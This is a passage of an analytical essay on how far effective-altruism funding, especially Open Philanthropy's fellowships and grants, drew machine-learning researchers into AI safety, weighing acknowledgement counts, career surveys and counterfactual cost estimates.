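A single co-author can also determine whether a paper has a link. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy, noticed a similar problem in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues but left out another from the same year that had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that the first paper had co-authors at DeepMind.

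A paper without a link may still be by someone EA money drew into the field. If a professor wins a two-year grant, becomes interested in misalignment and keeps publishing on it with government money, they have no reason to thank the EA funder in the later papers. This is the lasting change Open Philanthropy hoped for, yet an analysis of acknowledgements would count those papers as outside growth.

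### Why 120 papers is too low

Researchers don't always name their funders. Grassano and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of papers whose funder was already known. Researchers had named the funder in 75% of the papers supported by an Australian medical agency, but in only 53% of those supported by Dutch climate programmes. If recipients of Open Philanthropy's money left it out at similar rates, the true count would be between 160 and 226 papers rather than 120, or 7% to 10% of the total.

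Machine-learning researchers may be more careful than that. When Grassano and colleagues emailed authors whose papers named no funder, the replies suggested that fewer than 3% of all the cancer papers had received outside funding but named none of it. But fewer than 40% of those authors replied, and the check didn't cover papers that named one funder and omitted another. Some omissions are deliberate. *Getting to the bottom of research funding* (Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers who win several grants for very similar work may not want this known.

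The conference study searched only the first part of each paper's acknowledgements, and its authors estimate that they missed about 10% of the links to organisations.

A larger problem is money that passes through another organisation. *A systematic mapping of funders of maternal health intervention research 2000–2012* lists as a limitation that an acknowledgement names the immediate funder, which may have received the money from someone else. Such indirect funding is common in AI safety. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one author's compilation of 323 events in the field's history, Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood's researchers could reasonably list only their employer on a paper.

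MATS, the mentorship programme that Open Philanthropy supports, led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation. Some of these probably acknowledge Open Philanthropy and are already counted, but even if none were, adding all 48 would bring the total to only 168, or 7%. The count can also miss EA money given through government grants. Someone with a grant from the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems may thank only the agency, although Open Philanthropy helped to fund the programme.

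It is less clear how far back to trace the money. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. It would be hard to defend crediting that grant with OpenAI's safety papers from 2025, because investors have since put in far more. But if a small early grant kept a centre from closing, it might be reasonable to credit the grant with everything the centre's staff published afterwards.

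The analysis also leaves out work that never became a main-conference paper, and some grants pay for meetings rather than papers. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records $12,545 for a workshop in Vancouver where machine-learning researchers could meet policy experts. That grant could have introduced several people to the subject even if no main-conference paper mentioned the grant.

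### Why it can also overstate what the money did

An acknowledgement counts the same whether a funder paid for the whole project or for one co-author's travel. Grassano and colleagues found an average of 3.3 funders in the cancer papers that named any, and Aagaard and colleagues found an average of 2.3 in a dataset on food science and renewable energy. If the 120 safety papers resemble either group, and we divide each paper equally among its funders, Open Philanthropy's share is equivalent to 36 to 52 whole papers. Dividing credit equally and giving every funder full credit are both arbitrary. Some authors may also name a prestigious funder that had little to do with the work.

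The figure of 120 is also a count of papers, not researchers. It is little help in working out how much of the money went to safety research, because the study checked funders only for papers it had already classified as safety. Many Open Phil AI Fellows worked on ordinary machine learning and presumably thanked Open Philanthropy in those papers too. Searching the acknowledgements of all 55,794 conference papers would show how much of the research Open Philanthropy supported was about safety.

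Some of the papers would have appeared without the funding. A maintainer of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* proposed a strict test for excluding such work. Steinhardt thought the test unreasonable because it demanded that a paper be irreplaceable. He agreed that papers similar to some of those in dispute would probably have come out within three years, but said that most of the database's papers from DeepMind and from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley would fail the same test.

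Steinhardt acknowledged that he was biased because his collaborators had written some of the disputed papers. His argument is still reasonable if the aim is to recognise good research, since getting a useful method three years early may be well worth a grant. But the maintainer's question matters more for counting recruits.

### Who paid for the rest

When a paper names no EA funder, its acknowledgements don't reliably show who paid for it. Universities cover much of the cost of research through salaries, and authors rarely thank their employer. Governments have also become important funders of AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and counts $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research.

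That claim is doubtful. The compilation adds up individual grants and leaves out donors' overall totals. It comes to about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and the middle of 2026, but Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's donations at $409 million in 2025 alone. Government spending has grown, and some of it has presumably paid for conference papers, but these figures don't show that it exceeds philanthropy. Both totals also include policy work and institutes' running costs, so neither measures how much money reached university researchers.

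### Were academics already doing this work?

EA funders may have underestimated the field from the start. In a 2020 post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued that academics outside EA might already be contributing about as much to AI safety as the EA community was. Few of them described their work as AI safety, but academic AI research is enormous, and Leech thought that some work on making present systems robust or understandable would also help control much more advanced ones.

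Leech started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find how much of their work was relevant to long-term safety, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the relevant share of all academic AI research. C is the share that makes AI more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the proportion of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the proportion of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech then applied an 80% discount, so five academics doing relevant work count as much as one person working directly on the long-term problem.

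As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C at 80%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%. The relevant share is then 0.9%, or the equivalent of 810 people, which the discount reduces to 162. One of Leech's measures of the EA side, a review of the year's research, covered about 110 people in 2019, so with these inputs the two contributions would be similar in size.

SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. If only 1% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem, the estimate falls from 162 people to 16. Leech didn't claim to know the right values. He called his confidence interval "vast" and said readers shouldn't trust the averages. Even with cautious assumptions, though, he could not get the bottom of the range down to zero. He later judged that the post's argument was sound even though its numbers were wrong.

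The main objection in the comments was that people rarely solve a problem they aren't trying to solve. A commenter named Buck thought alignment probably needed "really focused attention", and that researchers with other aims would contribute little to its core problems. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but guessed that EA safety researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. With the invented numbers above, each academic would then contribute about 6% as much as an EA researcher, a discount of 94% instead of 80%.

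Buck also pointed out that Leech considered two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone more significant than the nine useful ideas he had listed from two decades of academic work. Those nine included adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had happened to come across. He agreed that weighting research by its value would be better than counting people, but nobody seemed to have a good way to do it.

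Another commenter, Vojta, was unsure how much less useful research was when the researchers didn't know about the risks from advanced AI. It might be 10% less useful, or 98%. If the loss was large, Vojta argued, that was a reason to get more academics to do the research for the right reasons, not to ignore academia. This is close to the argument for EA academic funding.

Leech also expected academics to do more safety work over time, and eventually far more than EA. That has only partly happened. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and nonprofits are doing a growing share of the research that universities used to do. The conference figures show rapid growth outside the tracked organisations, which fits Leech's prediction, but counting papers overstates universities' share of the work because companies don't publish everything they do.

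Leech counted relevant work whatever its purpose. Like the broad definition of safety research, this makes the field larger and leaves fewer newcomers among the funded professors. One commenter suggested FLI's 2015 grantees as further examples of academics outside EA who did relevant research. These grantees are also the first recruits on the EA funders' lists, so a careless comparison could count their work both as research from outside EA and as a result of EA funding.

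If Buck is right, much of the research classed as safety in the conference study may do little for the core problems, and the EA-funded share of the rest could be much larger than 5%. As a rough illustration, suppose that only the 600 papers with a link to a tracked organisation or funder were aimed at those problems. Open Philanthropy's 120 would then be 20%. This assumption is too generous to the 600 papers, because some outsiders work directly on misalignment and some company papers don't, but it shows how much the share depends on which research counts.

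The conference study scored how central safety is to each paper. Comparing the scores of papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy with those of the rest could narrow the disagreement. If those papers scored higher, it would suggest that the money went to more focused research than most of the field was doing, though that could be a selection effect.

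## What do researchers say drew them in?

A paper's acknowledgements show who paid for it, but not why its authors took up the subject. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of machine-learning researchers why they moved into AI safety. But Open Philanthropy has run a survey on the careers of people it already knew, other surveys have asked machine-learning researchers what they think of safety research, and a few academics have described how attitudes in their departments changed.

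### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had led them to their work. Most were doing or considering work that Open Philanthropy's staff thought especially valuable for the long-run future, such as biosecurity, reducing risks from AI, or helping the EA community grow. The staff wanted to know which efforts to attract such people were worth funding.

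Open Philanthropy staff found respondents by asking advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good, but had begun to look that way only since the middle of 2017. Invitees also had to know EA ideas well enough, or have a close enough tie to someone in the community, that a long questionnaire about EA wouldn't seem strange to them. Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or were closely associated with it. The staff invited 242 people, offering each $200, and 217 took part. That response rate of about 90% is very high, but it only means that the respondents represent the people Open Philanthropy chose to invite.

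Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. The size of the "AI technical" category appears only in a chart, and even an exact figure would be a poor count of technical safety researchers, because Rose was classifying likely plans. Many respondents were young and went into a large "unsure" category. About 15% had clear interest or experience in two or more areas, and Rose had to pick one for them. About 39% of respondents, or 85 people, had a doctorate or were working towards one, which gives a rough upper limit on how many were the kind of people that EA academic funding paid. That figure includes every subject, so the number in machine learning was presumably much lower.

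### What the respondents gave credit to

Open Philanthropy asked about influences in two main ways. Respondents first listed, in their own words, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose their top four factors. Later they rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing, and groups or forums, all connected with EA or neighbouring communities. "Slightly helped" was worth one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, and respondents could also take points away for anything that had hindered them. Rose divided the credit like this:

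| Influence | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share when individual people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Individual people | Not on the list | About 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other writing | 20–30% | About 15% |
| Groups and forums | 10–20% | About 10% |

The right-hand column is less reliable because it depends on the top-four question alone. It also leaves out most of the answers to that question, since only about 38% of the factors respondents chose were specific people or items on the list. The rest ranged from "EA community" to a supportive family. About half of all the factors had no clear connection with EA, although all the respondents knew that an EA funder was asking.

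Universities appear in the results mainly because of their EA student groups. These student groups received 65% to 75% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups of all kinds, and the ones at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55%. Teaching mattered much less. About 4% of respondents first came across EA or related ideas in a class, and only one of them mentioned a computer science class.

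The results have no separate category for grants or fellowships, so they don't measure what share of the credit went to funding. The closest measure is Open Philanthropy's own rank on the list of 34. It came first or second when respondents rated the items or chose their favourites from the list, but only 13th or 15th when they wrote about their lives without prompting. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, because they could not tell how much respondents were crediting it for funding other items on the list, and because the staff who read the answers knew who had written them. The low ranking is more informative. Few of these people thought of the funder when they explained how they had got where they were, even though many probably had reason to be grateful to it.

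### Who is missing

This survey could not have counted mainstream recruits even if it had asked better questions about money. Open Philanthropy's advisers might never have thought to recommend a computer vision professor who won a grant and moved into alignment but had no other connection to EA. The typical respondent had heard of EA ideas by about age 20, when few people have settled on a research subject, and went on to a career that the community considers important. Someone like this may be a valuable addition to AI safety but did not leave another area of machine learning to join it.

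The survey also missed people who never entered the field or had left. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories" and expected to learn little from them about whether anything had driven people away. A researcher who went to one workshop, disliked the people there and returned to their previous subject had almost no chance of being invited to take the survey.

The survey also took place before Open Philanthropy had chosen its last two classes of AI Fellows or made any of the 2022 alignment grants, so it could not have captured their effects. Rose thought that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes the Future of Life Institute's first competition and the first class of Open Phil AI Fellows.

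### Approving of safety research and doing it

Surveys of machine-learning researchers are more representative in one respect, because they sample published authors instead of a funder's contacts. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe one from autumn 2019, which an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford helped fund. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it had at the time, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

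Far fewer had done any safety research, with only 15% choosing "very familiar (worked on the topic)". Even that is probably much too high for narrow safety research, because Zhang and colleagues defined safety for respondents as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Many people in ordinary machine learning could say they had worked on that. By the conference study's stricter definition, about 0.3% of papers accepted in 2019 were about safety.

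The definition may also explain some of the rise since 2016. The earlier survey defined safety research as aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making AI more capable, and listed research on long-term existential risks as one example. Work on trustworthy systems is easier to support than work on human extinction, so opinion may have changed less than the two percentages did.

The most recent comparable figure seems to be from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to DailyAI, about 70% of them wanted safety research prioritized more. Support had therefore hardly changed since 2019, even though ChatGPT had come out and safety's share of papers at the leading conferences had risen roughly fivefold.

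So approval of safety research is a poor indicator of how many people do it. It is easy to say that safety should have a higher priority, and many respondents may have meant that somebody else should work on it. Some were also concerned about the risks. The median respondent in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similar outcome.

The gap between approval and practice offers some support for the reasoning behind EA academic funding. If most researchers already approved of safety research in 2019 and few did any, a funder could hope to recruit some of them with money and collaborators, without changing their minds first. But AI companies could recruit from the same group by offering interesting models and high salaries.

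### How academics describe the change

Academics who spoke to Transformer remembered a colder reception than the surveys suggest. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and the researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

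These memories don't necessarily conflict with the surveys. In 2019 a researcher could have wanted more work on reliable systems while thinking that anyone who talked about AI escaping human control was a crank. If this attitude was common, the 68% is a bad estimate of how many researchers were open to the narrow safety research that EA funders most wanted, and the funders' ties to a movement could have put off some potential recruits. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers, make established academics think the people there are overconfident and know very little. A grant may not be enough to persuade a professor to join a community with that reputation.

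AI safety's reputation has since improved, at least among students. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, the mentorship programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. Dewey's 2017 point that professors lacked interested students seems out of date, and students may now be changing what professors work on.

Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described something like this in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were writing about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Newcomers wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that traces a network's computations step by step, and their demand for supervisors pushed some established language researchers towards the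 subject.

The joke describes a plausible way for outside money to change a professor's subject without any single grant being decisive. Students arrive with an interest, a funder will pay for them, and the professor can get both the students and the money by changing research topics slightly. Dan Hendrycks, the former Open Phil AI Fellow, also thinks grantmakers had some influence. He has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. He was criticizing the choice of topic, so he had no reason to flatter the funders by exaggerating their influence.

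It is less clear how much the professors' research changed. Some language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. If the methods are so similar, a professor could have joined the new field mainly by using its name. This matters for any count of recruits because interpretability is the largest topic among safety papers at the leading conferences.

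The testimony comes from only a few people, most of them chosen by a journalist. Krueger and Saphra were also talking about academics in general, not about how a grant had changed their own research. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That funding doesn't seem to have made the coverage flattering, since the article criticises AI safety for being too insular and details the close ties between researchers and their donors.

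### Why people's own explanations are unreliable

Open Philanthropy's survey contains some direct evidence that people describe their own careers inconsistently. Open Philanthropy staff looked closely at 50 respondents' answers. About a fifth had named a particular organisation, piece of writing or group as one of the most important influences on their lives, but chose a different one over it after seeing the list of 34. The staff suspected that some people, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, answered whether they liked it.

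Funding is especially easy to leave out because it often reaches people through somebody else. If the hypothetical Professor Hale's student who later joined an AI company were asked what drew them into safety, they would probably mention Hale or a paper that had impressed them. They might not know who had paid for their place. Similarly, a respondent to Open Philanthropy's survey could have given all the credit to an organisation that existed only because of a grant. Self-reports can therefore understate the effect of funding even when everyone is honest.

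Researchers can also overstate how much the funding influenced them. A professor who hopes to have a grant renewed has a good reason to tell the funder that it was decisive, but might tell colleagues that the questions had become more interesting, which sounds better than changing topics for money. Someone who relabelled an existing project to win a grant is unlikely to admit it to the funder or to colleagues.

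Some researchers will not know what drew them in. Someone who took up safety in 2022 or 2023 may have received a grant, tried ChatGPT for the first time and seen colleagues start to take the subject seriously, all within about a year. If asked several years later which of these was decisive, they may pick the one that makes the best story.

A more useful survey would begin with everyone who has written a safety paper, whether or not they had EA funding, and add rejected applicants and people who have left the field. Someone independent of the funders would run it. Before mentioning any grant, they would ask each person how their research had changed, and they could then check the answers against publication records. If a professor credits a grant with starting their interest in misalignment but published a paper on it a year before applying, the paper is better evidence of when that interest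 began.

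## How much of the change would have happened without the money?

Publication records can show when a professor's interest in misalignment began, but not what the professor would have done without a grant. The effect of EA academic funding is a difference between two numbers at the same date:

effect = safety researchers with the funding − safety researchers without it

Nobody can observe how many researchers AI safety would have had without the funding. Comparing the field with its own past doesn't isolate the funding's effect. If a field grew from 200 people to 1,000 but would have reached 900 anyway, the funding added only 100 of the 800 new people. A list of grantees includes people who would have entered the field anyway, and leaves out those who entered because of a grant to somebody else.

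### What an additional researcher costs

An estimate of a fellowship's effect depends heavily on how many fellows would have done safety research without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose, in an invented example roughly the size of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, that a funder spends $9 million on 40 fellows, and 24 of them (60%) still do safety research some years later. If 16 of the 40 (40%) would have done so anyway, the fellowship added eight researchers, at about $1.1 million each.

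| Share who would have done safety research anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | $375,000 |
| 20% | 16 | $563,000 |
| 40% | 8 | $1.1 million |
| 50% | 4 | $2.3 million |
| 55% | 2 | $4.5 million |
| 60% | 0 | No additional researchers |

Retention is 60% in every row. If one person thinks 40% of fellows would have entered AI safety anyway and another thinks 55%, their estimates of the cost per additional researcher will differ by a factor of four, even if they agree about what every fellow does now. Better tracking of former fellows would therefore not settle their disagreement.

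The table also treats every additional researcher as permanent. Suppose that four of the eight in the 40% row would have taken up safety two years later without the fellowship. Those four are then additional for only two years, so over ten years the programme adds 48 years of research instead of 80, and each added year costs about $188,000 instead of $113,000.

Other funders make the effect of the money harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy let students apply even if they already had funding, so a fellow may have given up a scholarship that then went to another student. If that student also took up safety, the fellowship added a researcher who isn't on any list of fellows.

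### Did the field grow when the funder spent more?

The timing of papers and grants offers a rough test. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, safety's share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose slowly to 1.0% in 2022 and then quickly to 8.3% in 2026. But Open Philanthropy's funding for technical AI safety seems to have peaked in 2022, before most of that rise. A LessWrong user called 22tom reached that conclusion in *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* after spending a few hours sorting the grants. Excluding evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

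While those grants fell by 83%, safety's share of papers roughly quadrupled. But people whom a grant draws in don't leave the field just because the funder spends less the following year, so it is fairer to compare each year's money with the field's growth than with its size. Hiring a student, running experiments and getting a paper accepted also take time, so the next table allows two years.

| Year of grants | Technical grants, excluding evaluations | Rise in safety's share two years later |
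|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | 2.7 percentage points |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | 1.9 percentage points |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | 2.2 percentage points |

In the first two rows, growth is roughly proportional to the money, at about $23 million per percentage point. At that rate, the 2024 grants should have been followed by a rise of about half a point in 2026. The actual rise was more than four times as large, so either something else was driving the growth by then or the money takes much longer than two years to have an effect. The match in the first two rows may be a coincidence. ChatGPT came out about seven months after Open Philanthropy made its alignment grants in April 2022, so the timing of the growth fits either one as a cause.

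22tom's figures are also a poor measure of academic funding. They cover all kinds of recipients, including nonprofits, and 22tom classified most grants by name alone and expected some errors. Leaving out evaluations removes a lot of university funding. Evaluations and benchmarks made up about 68% of the $28 million that 22tom counted for 2024, and benchmark grants to teams at Stanford, New York University, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon came to about $6.6 million.

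Annual totals for a single funder also vary widely, because one large award can raise the total for one year and then pay salaries for several. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, which covers the years up to mid-2022, fitted a straight line to annual giving and found a rise of about $9 million a year, but the line explained only 40% of the variation. The later fall may not have lasted. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving's donations in 2025 covers much more than technical research, but it is hard to reconcile with the funder withdrawing from the field.

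Favaloro blamed the fall in spending on a shortage of grantmakers, partly because people with the necessary technical knowledge were hard to hire. If that is the main explanation, the fall had little to do with how many researchers wanted to work on safety, which makes it more informative than an ordinary budget cut. The field kept growing quickly, so by 2024 its growth probably didn't depend much on new grants from Open Philanthropy, though it may still have depended on old ones.

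### The case for organic growth

After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, anyone could talk to a capable language model and look for ways to make it produce lies, flattery or dangerous advice. A professor who had thought of misalignment as speculation could give a student a small project on it and expect results within months, without needing a grant from a funder concerned about human extinction.

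AI companies also needed some of the same research for their products. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards account for about 40% of the safety papers at the leading conferences, and all three help companies sell chatbots that follow instructions and don't give embarrassing answers. Students who learn these methods can hope for well-paid jobs. Governments then set up their own institutes and grant programmes.

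Safety research also grew in countries where EA funders paid few professors, which is weak evidence that some of the change would have happened without the money. In Germany, for example, ETO's *AI safety* shows the number of safety articles rising by 139% between 2019 and 2024, about twice the American rate. The evidence is weak because German students may have entered the field through papers that American grants paid for.

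ChatGPT explains less of the growth in safety's share of papers. It drew people into every kind of research on language models, and the number of papers on making models more capable also grew. Safety's share rose about eightfold between 2022 and 2026, so something must have made safety grow faster than the rest. AI companies' needs could explain much of the faster growth in red-teaming, but less of it in research on whether models scheme against their developers, which had few commercial uses.

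### The case for delayed effects

A grant can take a decade to have its full effect. A student who started a doctorate in 2018 might have finished in 2023, become a professor in 2024 and hired two students that autumn. Those students' first papers would have appeared in 2025 or 2026. On this timetable, EA funders spent the slow years before 2022 paying to train the field's future teachers. The test above would then measure the effect too early, because it allows for a delay of only two years.

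Open Philanthropy made a similar claim about public opinion when it looked back on 2023, writing that its "early commitment to AI safety has contributed to increased awareness of the associated risks". It mentioned the Center for AI Safety, which former fellow Dan Hendrycks directs. The claim is plausible, but any funder would like to believe this about its early grants.

An early grant can greatly help a researcher's career. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants to a large academic funding programme who scored just above and just below the funding threshold. Despite nearly identical review scores, those just above it received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years. If the same happens in AI safety, a small grant in 2015 could have helped someone win much larger government grants later and hire students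 with them. But later funders have limited budgets, so the early winner may win grants that another safety researcher would otherwise have won, which would not make the field larger.

Teaching alone can't account for the recent growth. Suppose, generously, that ten of the 41 Open Phil AI Fellows had become professors by 2024 and that each supervised five students on safety. Together, the professors and students would be 60 people, less than 5% of even the low estimate of about 1,250 authors for the safety papers of 2026. Funded professors who were never fellows would add more, but a large delayed effect would have to come mainly from papers that gave later entrants a problem to work on and from respected people who made safety a less risky career choice.

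Both explanations could be largely right, because early research may have been most useful once ChatGPT had created a demand for it. For example, a hypothetical field of 100 researchers might grow to 200 with EA funding alone, to 600 with ChatGPT alone, and to 1,000 with both. Compared with having both, the field would have 400 fewer researchers without the funding and 800 fewer without ChatGPT. These effects add up to 1,200, although the field grew by only 900, because the 300 researchers who joined only because both causes were present are counted twice. The two causes' shares of the growth therefore need not total 100%.

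Some observations would still help to distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | If growth was mostly organic | If delayed effects were large |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' training | Few studied or worked with anyone whom EA funders had paid | Many did |
| Newcomers' first safety papers | They build mainly on companies' models and reports | They use problems, methods or data from earlier funded papers |
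| Universities | Those without EA grants grew as fast as similar ones with them | Those with grants grew earlier or faster |
| Dates of entry | Entries rise after major model releases, whoever the supervisor is | Entries rise a few years after each round of grants |

The first row is the easiest to misread, because some students had already decided to work on safety when they chose a funded professor. A lack of connections would be stronger evidence. If most newcomers had never worked with a funded researcher and their first papers cited little funded work, it would be hard to argue that early grants caused much of the growth.

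### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have studied the same question in fields with better data. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch research topics. The NIH lets scientists propose most projects themselves, but it also runs grant competitions for particular subjects, such as brain tumours in children. These competitions resemble Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for alignment projects.

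*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) first compared winners of NIH funding with losers whose proposals were equally good. Some applicants had a better chance of winning only because of NIH budget constraints unrelated to their proposals, so later differences between the groups probably came from the money. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years.

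Myers then looked at who chose to apply. Each competition offered about $2 million to $3 million in total, and some scientists would have had to move much further from their earlier work than others to enter. He used the sums on offer, these distances and the scientists' decisions to apply to estimate how much money made up for a given change of subject. He estimated that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. NIH's usual grants are much smaller.

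The exact price depends on how the change is measured. In an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a small change of one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were far more likely to pursue a competition close to their own research, and money mattered much less. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

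EA grants were small by this standard. The average award was about $190,000 in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, $220,000 in the fellowship and $690,000 in the 2022 alignment programme. If machine learning researchers were as reluctant to change topics as medical researchers, these sums would have attracted mainly people already close to the subject. That fits the last class of fellows, most of whom were already studying alignment, and David Bau, who could use a method he already had.

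But changing topics is probably easier in machine learning. A biomedical laboratory may need different equipment, samples and staff to study another disease, while someone who has spent years studying the inner workings of image classifiers can download a language model and apply many of the same methods. Myers's dollar figures therefore don't apply to machine learning, but his finding that money mostly attracts people whose work is already similar probably does, because experts in any field lose some of the value of their expertise when they leave it.

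The effects faded after four to five years, and the 2022 alignment grants are too recent to rule out the same pattern. Those grants were for up to two years, so a professor who still published on safety in 2026 had continued after the funding ended, which is important evidence of a change but doesn't show that it is permanent. Enough time has passed to check whether the change lasted for the winners of the 2015 competition.

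Doctoral students should be easier to move than professors because they have less to give up, but changing discipline early also has drawbacks. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that doctoral applicants who wanted to switch discipline were 1.3 percentage points less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who did not. Those who enrolled were 12.9 percentage points less likely to graduate, and published no better on average. Moving from computer vision to AI safety is a much smaller change, usually within one department, so the drawbacks are probably smaller. The admissions penalty was also significantly smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new discipline. If this holds for AI safety, a funded professor might help newcomers just by writing them a recommendation.

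Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. The Open Phil AI Fellowship came closer than most, but none of its first seven winners clearly moved into narrow safety research, so removing the financial obstacle may not be enough to get researchers to switch.

### What happens to rejected applicants

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found a result that would make a list of grantees even less useful. They compared winners of targeted competitions run by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. They measured how closely each scientist's publications matched the topic of the call, before and after the call.

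Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners and losers moved at a similar rate, with no statistically significant difference between them. A winner's change of topic is therefore poor evidence for what the grant did, although the money may have had a modest effect that the study missed.

The result has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for EA funders. The applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, in which case the call changed little. Or writing a proposal may have drawn them in, by making them read about the subject, think of experiments and find collaborators, so that some went ahead even after being turned down. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations.

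If the second explanation is right, the funders may have had most of their effect on people they turned down. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications for its first four classes of fellows and chose 30 people. If the work of applying drew just 2% of the roughly 1,100 others into AI safety, that would be 22 additional researchers, nearly three times as many as in the example above. Some people may have applied more than once, and most doctoral fellowship applications require less thought than a full research proposal, so the real figure could be far lower, or even zero if the first explanation is right.

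Myers and the Swedish researchers disagree about whether winning a grant changes what researchers study, at least for the first few years. They studied different countries, sciences and kinds of grant, and measured topics in different ways.

Grants can also have a surprisingly small effect on how much people publish. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Comparing winners with losers would mostly show that NIH picks good scientists, so they also compared proposals just above and just below the funding cut-off, which are very similar in quality but have very different chances of getting money. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years.

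An NIH grant of that size would normally appear in the acknowledgements of several papers. Most of those papers would have been published without the grant, perhaps because unsuccessful applicants found other money or carried on with a cheaper version of the project. The 120 safety papers with Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements could likewise include many that would have been written without its money.

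The $1.7 million figure can't be applied directly to AI safety, where it would imply that the $16.6 million of alignment grants produced about ten extra papers. Machine learning papers often cost less, and someone with a proposal about misalignment had fewer other places to ask for money in 2015, or even in 2022, than a cancer researcher did. Both differences would make the effect of each dollar larger. Jacob and Lefgren also counted all publications, whatever the subject. By that measure, a professor who replaced three papers on image recognition with three on misalignment would show no increase, even though this is the change Open Philanthropy wanted.

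### Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out

Open Philanthropy could carry out the most convincing study of its fellowship using every finalist's name, the reviewers' scores and the reasons for each decision, all of which it presumably still has. Someone who didn't know which finalists had won would classify what each was studying before applying and five years later. If 60% of the fellows and 40% of equally strong runners-up were doing safety research by then, the best estimate would be that the fellowship drew 20% of its fellows into the field.

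With so few fellows, that estimate would be imprecise. For 40 fellows and 40 runners-up, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points in either direction, so the result would be consistent with anything from no additional researchers to 17. Using 200 runners-up would narrow the range to between one and 15, but runners-up from further down the list would be less similar to the fellows.

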